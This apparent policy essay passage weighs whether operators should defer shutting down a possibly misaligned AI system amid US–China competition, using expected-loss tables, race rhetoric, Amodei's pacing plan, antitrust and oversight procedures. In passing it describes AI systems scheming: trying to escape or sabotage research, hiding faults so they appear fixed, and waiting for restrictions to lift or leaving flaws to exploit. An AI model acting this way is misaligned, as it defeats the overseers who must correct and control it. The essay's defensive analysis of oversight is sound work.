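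Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that the company invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build datacentres faster, to have the government use more AI, and to loosen copyright rules on training data. Some of these policies might well help the United States compete. But citing the same threat for every proposal doesn't help anyone choose between them, and the company would probably have wanted most of them anyway.

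Politicians have used the argument in the same way. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country would lose the race with China without the ban, but it did not become law. Announcing a hearing that same month, Senator Ted Cruz said America should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

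On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off an executive order on AI a few hours before he was due to sign it. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he said that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Yet Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the order's central measure as a voluntary arrangement for companies to show new models to the government before release, so a company could have declined if it thought it would lose its lead by taking part.

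Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds that the order would have told agencies to use AI models to strengthen government networks, so delaying it also delayed a defence against outside attackers. It also reports that the real reason for the delay was unclear and that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump may have had a specific objection to the text, but he did not explain in his public remarks how the order would have slowed anyone down.

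The fear of losing to China has supported opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials who thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under Trump, David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because America would win if the whole world used American technology. Both positions have serious defenders, but the claim that America must beat China is not by itself a reason for either.

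These people were arguing about rules for companies whose models they mostly considered safe enough, not deciding whether to switch off a suspect system. Still, the cases show how readily officials accept the argument even when the measure is much milder than shutting down a leading system.

### When the messenger profits

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Missile manufacturers made money from the fear of Soviet ICBMs, and the Soviet Union did eventually build more than 1,500 of them. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

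A warning is weaker evidence when whoever gives it stands to gain from it. If a company would warn about China whether d was 2 points or zero, its warning should not change anyone's estimate of d. The same reasoning applies to a clean report that a suspect AI writes about itself. An operator who ignores the warning still has to estimate d from other evidence, such as government tests of Chinese models or the attacks that researchers built with a model anyone can download, rather than assume it is zero.

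Some claims about outside threats are specific enough to check. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Officials could look for a project of that size, so the claim is more useful than a general warning about China.

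The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. This does not make its account of OpenAI's submission wrong, and anyone can check its count against the submission, but the article should get the same scrutiny as the companies it criticises.

### The same charge against people who warn about AI

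People can exaggerate the danger from AI for gain, just as they can exaggerate an outside threat. A company that wants a competitor's best system switched off has a reason to overstate the evidence that the system is misaligned. If p were really 4%, and a rival used publicity to persuade the operator that it was 10%, the operator would shut down a system that it should keep according to the base figures.

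This charge came up as soon as Amodei published his September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making the case to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

Palihapitiya has a point that limits on everyone's progress can protect the companies that are already ahead. After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a law requiring tests of the most advanced models and allowing unsafe ones to be blocked, and for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to countries like China. A large company can afford testing more easily than a small one, and the ban on chip sales would hold back some of Anthropic's rivals.

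But the testing law would bind Anthropic too, and the company promised to let outside evaluators into its systems without waiting for others to agree. Altman endorsed the call, even though his company had as much reason as anyone to resent a scheme that favoured Anthropic. Elon Musk also endorsed it, though Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his datacentres. A plan can help its author's company and still be a good idea. Palihapitiya's remark, at least as Berkowitz quotes it, is not about whether the danger is real.

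China's government objected for a different reason. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world.

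Beijing also has something to gain, since it would like to buy the chips. Its reaction is still what we would expect from Jervis's argument. Amodei presented a slowdown that kept America ahead as a safety measure, but a Chinese official could understandably read it as a plan to keep China behind. This objection is much stronger against the claim that China must not lead than against the claim that advanced AI may escape control. Because Amodei made both claims in one essay, Beijing could dismiss the warning about losing control by attacking the claim about China.

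Talk of a race can weaken the people in the other country who want caution. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

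### Telling a sincere argument from a pretext

Motives are hard to prove, so a committee deciding whether to defer the shutdown of a suspect system will learn more by checking how people argue. The most useful check is to ask, before the vote, what evidence would end the deferral. Suppose the executives say that a rival will be able to break into the country's power grid by December. They could agree in September to shut the system down if government testers have found no sign of that ability by the end of December.

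The condition has to be one that could occur. "Until China stops competing" is a promise never to stop. The intelligence agencies did better in September 1961. They wrote that the Soviet Union could add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963, but only with a major construction programme within the next year, which they expected to detect. After that, seeing no construction would count as evidence against a rapid build-up, whereas before 1961 a lack of sightings had carried almost no weight.

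A committee can also ask for the risks from the rival and from the suspect system to be estimated on the same basis, using either the worst case for both or the likely case for both. Anyone who cites secret evidence should be willing to show it to a few people with security clearance who gain nothing from the decision. The missile gap suggests that these reviewers should look for new evidence as well as review the old, because satellite photographs corrected the error after 40 advisers had failed to.

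The committee can also test the speaker's motive by proposing another way to meet the same threat. An executive who fears China should be fairly content for another American company with a sound system to take over the suspect system's defensive work. If the executive objects that this would hand customers to a competitor, the committee has learned that the executive was worried about that competitor rather than China.

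These checks can fail. A skilled advocate can offer a plausible condition and then find a new threat once it is met, so the committee should record the original reason and treat any replacement as a new proposal that needs its own vote. Sincere people can also pass every check and still be wrong. Kent and his colleagues seem to have believed their numbers, which were off by a factor of at least five.

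## Alternatives to full operation and full shutdown, and who should choose

An operator who considers only full operation and shutdown may overlook a better option. Graham and Wiener recommended looking for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk. For example, putting children in the back seat prevents most of the deaths that airbags cause without reducing the protection of adults in the front, so nobody has to weigh children's lives against adults' lives.

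### Comparing three options

Suppose the operator in the base example thinks its system is 3% likely to be misaligned. Running it for a year adds an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.006 from the system itself, but also provides protection worth 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0097. Full operation is therefore better than shutdown by 0.0037.

Suppose the operator could instead restrict the system to narrower uses, fewer permissions or fewer users, and that this would keep 60% of the protection and 10% of the danger. The protection would add 0.0058 and the danger would subtract 0.0006, for a gain of 0.0052 over shutdown. A committee that compared only full operation and shutdown would choose full operation and miss an option about 40% better.

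The best choice depends on the probability of misalignment:

| Probability of misalignment | Full operation, compared with shutdown | Restricted operation, compared with shutdown | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.0079 | +0.0057 | Full operation |
| 3% | +0.0037 | +0.0052 | Restricted operation |
| 5.7% | −0.0020 | +0.0045 | Restricted operation |
| 10% | −0.0110 | +0.0034 | Restricted operation |
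| 30% | −0.0530 | −0.0018 | Shutdown |

On these figures, restricted operation is the best option when p is between about 2.2% and 23%. An operator choosing only between full operation and full shutdown has to know whether p is above or below 4.8%, but one who can also restrict the system can be quite unsure about p and still choose well.

Restricted operation removes 90% of the danger but gives up 40% of the protection, so it is not strictly risk-superior to full operation. It would be if some other defence made up the lost protection.

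### Restricting the suspect system

Restriction works best when the system needs much less access for its protective work than it has. For example, a system that reads code and reports flaws to engineers can do most of that job without permission to change anything. But if a system has to stop intrusions within seconds, it needs the authority to act, and taking that authority away removes most of the protection.

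The figures of 60% and 10% are guesses, but the comparison holds even if they are somewhat wrong. At p = 3%, restricted operation still beats full operation if it leaves up to 35% of the danger, or if it keeps as little as 44% of the protection. Restriction also slows work, makes customers unhappy and requires staff to spend time checking the system's output.

A restricted system may be more dangerous than it looks if the work it still does can itself cause harm. A misaligned system that only reports flaws could still leave one out to exploit it later. Operators may also lift the restriction in an emergency, as happened with Patriot. If they lift it for one month a year and harm is equally likely at any time, the remaining danger rises from 10% to 17.5% of the unrestricted level. A misaligned system that waits for that month could be almost as dangerous as an unrestricted one.

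### Older models and other defences

The base example already includes a return to older, trusted models, which it assumes can do a fifth of the suspect system's protective work. If they could do half, the advantage of full operation over shutdown at p = 3% would fall from 0.0037 to less than 0.0001. A good fallback can therefore matter as much as better evidence about the suspect system.

Keeping an older, weaker model ready as a fallback takes computing power and staff time, so a company under pressure will be tempted not to do it. The fallback fails if attackers have become too capable for the older model to defend against, or if it has the same fault as the newer one, which is quite possible when the company trained both in similar ways. A weaker model with the same fault would at least have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe.

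Defences that don't need the suspect AI come closest to being risk-superior. Faster software updates, better-protected power grids and stockpiled vaccines reduce the external threat whether or not the system is running, and they make a shutdown less harmful. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the government invest more in cybersecurity and in defences against biological attack. It wanted early measures to be cheap or useful even if the feared AI risks never appeared, and these defences seem to qualify.

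However, a country can't rebuild its network security in the month a committee has to vote. The IFP also warns that some fields may favour attackers so strongly that nobody could prepare a defence in time. If biology is one of them, an operator who relies on its AI system to stop a pathogen may have no substitute for it.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives a competitive reason to invest in resilience. Jackson argues that AI accidents may become a normal part of life, so success depends on how much benefit a country or company has left after the losses from accidents. One that reaches advanced AI later but handles accidents better could benefit more over the years. This supports an operator who gives up two months to avoid a disaster. But Jackson relies on hypothetical scenarios that fall between great abundance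 and catastrophe, and his argument will not reassure anyone who thinks a rival could make a two-month lead permanent.

### Warning rivals

An operator that finds a dangerous fault in its system can tell its rivals, whose systems may have the same fault. In the earlier example, the system lowers the chance of external harm by 6 percentage points if the rival continues and by 1 point if it stops. If sharing the evidence raises the chance that the rival stops from 10% to 40%, the average protection falls from 5.5 points to 4. The break-even probability of misalignment then falls from about 12% to 9.1%, so an operator that thinks its system is 10% likely to be misaligned should now shut it down.

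Sharing the evidence with a rival is risky because it may reveal how the system works, where the operator's security is weak, or something a lawyer could use in court. Sharing also fails if the rival suspects a trick. A warning is more believable if the operator has already stopped its own system, and more useful if it comes with a test the rival can run on theirs.

American and Chinese officials may have a way to pass on such warnings. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

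### Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown

If all the leading developers slowed down together, each would lose much less by shutting down a suspect system. Amodei (2026) proposed a version of this slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

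His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress, with their governments' help.
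3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei ranked several possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that going somewhat slower "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

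A slowdown of this kind would make it easier to switch off a suspect system, though it would not itself do so, since Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In the earlier example, a four-month stop cut a six-month lead to two months. If an agreement halved the rival's speed, the same stop would leave a four-month lead.

Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, thinks the plan is far too weak. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 km/h is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks even less of Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Even if there are six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would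 add only 84 days in total. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that the wait could get longer over time.

His comparison is fair for someone who thinks that nobody can learn to control advanced AI in the time gained, but Amodei thinks researchers can. He considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he now believes an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

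### How other developers responded

Most of Amodei's competitors publicly agreed with him within a day or so. Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, and that it did not need to wait for new laws before working on safety. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, lists Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented. Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, so it had an obvious interest in a fast pace, though that does not make Huang wrong.

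Agreeing in public is easy. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. OpenAI postponed its sale because of safety concerns, which is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than a social media post.

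### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared. He wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He also telephoned Huang, who was on stage, and told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress.

Two weeks later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press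 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could help an operator find out whether its system is misaligned, but it does little for an operator worried about a rival, because none of the signatories promised to slow down.

Beijing called the American talk of danger fearmongering, and some Chinese suspicion of such talk was older. In June, after Anthropic had called on laboratories to slow or pause their most advanced research, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a share sale only days before making that call. Paul Triolo, an analyst interviewed by Forlini, thought Xi did want serious dialogue about the safety of advanced models. But the two governments had not yet agreed on basic matters such as which models to test and how.

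The White House announced its steps towards the AI incident hotline in September, during Xi's state visit to the United States. Amodei adds that it also took steps to encourage further cooperation.

A hotline would help each side warn the other. But it would give an operator no reason to believe a Chinese rival would match a shutdown, because reporting incidents does not oblige either side to shut down a system.

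### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law is also an obstacle for American companies. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly could count as one. Amodei wrote that companies would need a government waiver to coordinate on pace.

Less than a week after his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The alleged victims are people who pay for the companies' chatbots (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the executives' public statements, including their remarks about a waiver (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). A company that openly says it will stop if others do may therefore be giving its critics evidence.

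The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and freedom from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to organise safety talks.

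Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether joint safety work fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver.

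Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from switching off its own system, because that takes no agreement with anyone. Warning competitors about a fault is much easier to defend than agreeing with them on a release schedule. A company that cites antitrust law as a reason to keep a suspect system running should therefore explain which step the law forbids. Antitrust is a more serious problem for a joint slowdown, but a law that set the pace for everyone would mostly avoid it, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a private deal.

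### Waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 goes much further than Amodei's. It recommends a deal between all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

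The openness would address two causes of deferral. Rivals could see whether others had stopped, and a company that found a fault would find it hard to hide. But a leading company that opened up without a deal would give away much of its advantage, and might lose its lead faster than if it had shut its system down.

The plan's biggest drawback is that it would delay any benefits of superintelligence by more than a decade, including medical treatments that would come too late for many people. It also fails if one large country stays out or cheats. Verification is a serious problem because much of the technology for it does not exist yet. The IFP's recommendations include a consortium to develop that technology, prizes, hardware for testing it and one fully verifiable datacentre.

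There is also very little time, since the AI Futures Project itself now expects AI capability to take off in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors know that governments will probably ignore them, but think it worth recommending what would be good. The plan gives an operator with a suspect system a reason to support negotiations, but not to keep the system running until they succeed.

### Who may defer, and who has to prove what

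At least some of the people who decide whether to defer a shutdown should have nothing to gain from deferral. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring approval from its Board and Trust when competitors' risks play a major role in a decision. The voting rule also matters. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to keep Agent-4 running. Under a two-thirds rule, deferral would have failed by one vote.

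Under a two-thirds rule, four members out of ten could shut down a sound system, so the rule makes more sense if it applies only after a warning sign that the operator has defined in advance.

The IFP suggests setting thresholds in advance for a related problem, the automation of AI research. The government would specify which activities are likely to be dangerous and at what level. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading the AI it already had. People who disagree about the future may still be able to agree on such a rule, because someone who thinks AI will never reach the threshold expects to lose little by accepting it.

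An operator could do the same for suspicion. One strong warning sign might lead to restricted operation, while two independent signs or clear evidence of lying might lead to shutdown. Thresholds fail when nobody can tell whether they have been crossed, as Anthropic found with its old threshold for AI research, or when the evidence takes an unforeseen form. Reviewers should therefore be able to call for a vote even if no threshold has been crossed.

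The burden of proof determines what happens when a committee can't decide. If people who want a shutdown must prove misalignment, the system keeps running when the result is unclear, but hardly any system could continue if people who want deferral had to prove that it is safe. Restricted operation is probably a better default after a warning sign, with the burden on anyone who wants either full operation or shutdown. It was the best choice across a wide range of probabilities in the example above, and an undecided committee's estimate is likely to fall within that range.

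### Deferrals that expire

A deferral should expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and the system should then shut down unless the committee votes to renew. Supporters of deferral then have to win a vote each period to keep the system running, whereas without an expiry date opponents would have to win a vote to stop it. An expiry date works only if a fallback is ready, since otherwise the committee will feel forced to renew.

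Renewing a deferral can become routine. One remedy is to cap the total added risk from a series of deferrals. At p = 3% and a 20% yearly chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe, full operation adds about 0.05% risk a month, and restricted operation adds about 0.005%. If the cap were 0.2%, the committee could approve four months of full operation or 40 months of restricted operation before it had to ask a higher authority. This would give executives who wanted more time a good reason to accept restrictions.

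They would also have a reason to lower their estimate of p, so someone independent should make the estimate. Amodei's embedded evaluators might be suitable, and Anthropic has begun working with some. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators with full access but no power to stop anything would give a committee better information without forcing the committee to act on it. They would have more influence if a renewal needed their consent, or if they could publish their refusal.

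The courts provide another check. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's view that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from liability for harm caused by its carelessness. If a written record showed that executives had renewed a deferral against their reviewers' advice, the company could have to pay large damages. Mowshowitz adds that liability is not enough. In the worst cases it would have almost no effect, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe and there might be nobody left to sue.

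### Stopping after strong evidence of scheming

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a stricter rule for a company that finds evidence that one of its models is scheming, for example by seriously trying to escape or to sabotage research during normal use. The company would have to tell the public and halt almost all use of that model and every other model at least as capable. It could resume only if independent experts with no stake in the decision believed that running the model was the company's best way to reduce risk. If the government had appointed a suitable group, that group would decide. The company would publish the decision, the reasons and the experts' names before resuming use.

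The rule would still apply if the company thought it had found and fixed the cause. This is sensible, because a model that had learned to hide its scheming would also look fixed, as happens in *AI 2027* after OpenBrain's quick repairs. The rule also covers models that have shown no signs of scheming, since they may have the same fault. The company could still use its weaker models.

The break-even figures support a halt here. If strong evidence raises p to 50%, full operation is worse than shutdown by 0.095 and restricted operation by 0.007. Someone who favours deferral could reply that d might be far larger than 2 points in a real emergency. The proposal allows for that, because the experts could decide that an outside threat justified running the model, a judgement the company would no longer make about its own product.

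This would be the most expensive of the procedures, since a company could lose all its best models in a day. The company would therefore have a strong reason not to look for evidence of scheming, or to describe what it finds as something milder. The rule would work much better if outside evaluators also looked for evidence.

### Speed, secrecy and democratic authority

One objection to any panel is that it is slow. Attackers can break into a network in minutes, while independent experts might need weeks to study a model. An operator could partly solve this by letting one named officer defer a shutdown for, say, three days. Even at p = 50%, three days of full operation would add a risk of only about 0.08%, compared with 10% for a year. But this assumes that the danger is spread evenly over time. A scheming system that knows it has been caught may act within those three days, so the officer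 should have to restrict it at once.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because announcing that a country's best defensive system is off could invite an attack, and publicly describing a fault might help criminals exploit it. The operator could tell a few cleared reviewers immediately and the public on a fixed later date, once a replacement was running. Without a fixed date, officials would probably find reasons to keep postponing the announcement as well.

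An episode in June 2026 shows why outsiders eventually need to hear the reasons. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Parekh writes that the company's best models were off the market for 20 days. People who knew only that much could not tell whether the government had been prudent, mistaken or vindictive. The episode also suggests that a leading company can survive a short withdrawal from the market, since by October Anthropic shared the top score on Epoch AI's general index.

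A decision that might leave a country open to attack is normally one for its government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry should not police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Independent experts could decide instead, but nobody elected them. But an elected government may want to win the race more than the companies do, and a catastrophe would also kill people in other countries, who had no vote.

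One option is to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Technical reviewers would estimate how likely the system is to be misaligned and how much harm it could do. Intelligence analysts with nothing to gain from the decision would estimate how much protection the system provides. Elected officials would decide how bad defeat by an adversary would be compared with losing control of AI, a judgment no expert can make for them. The officials could still overrule the reviewers and keep the system running, but they would have to do so in their own names, and their decision would expire after 30 days like any other deferral.
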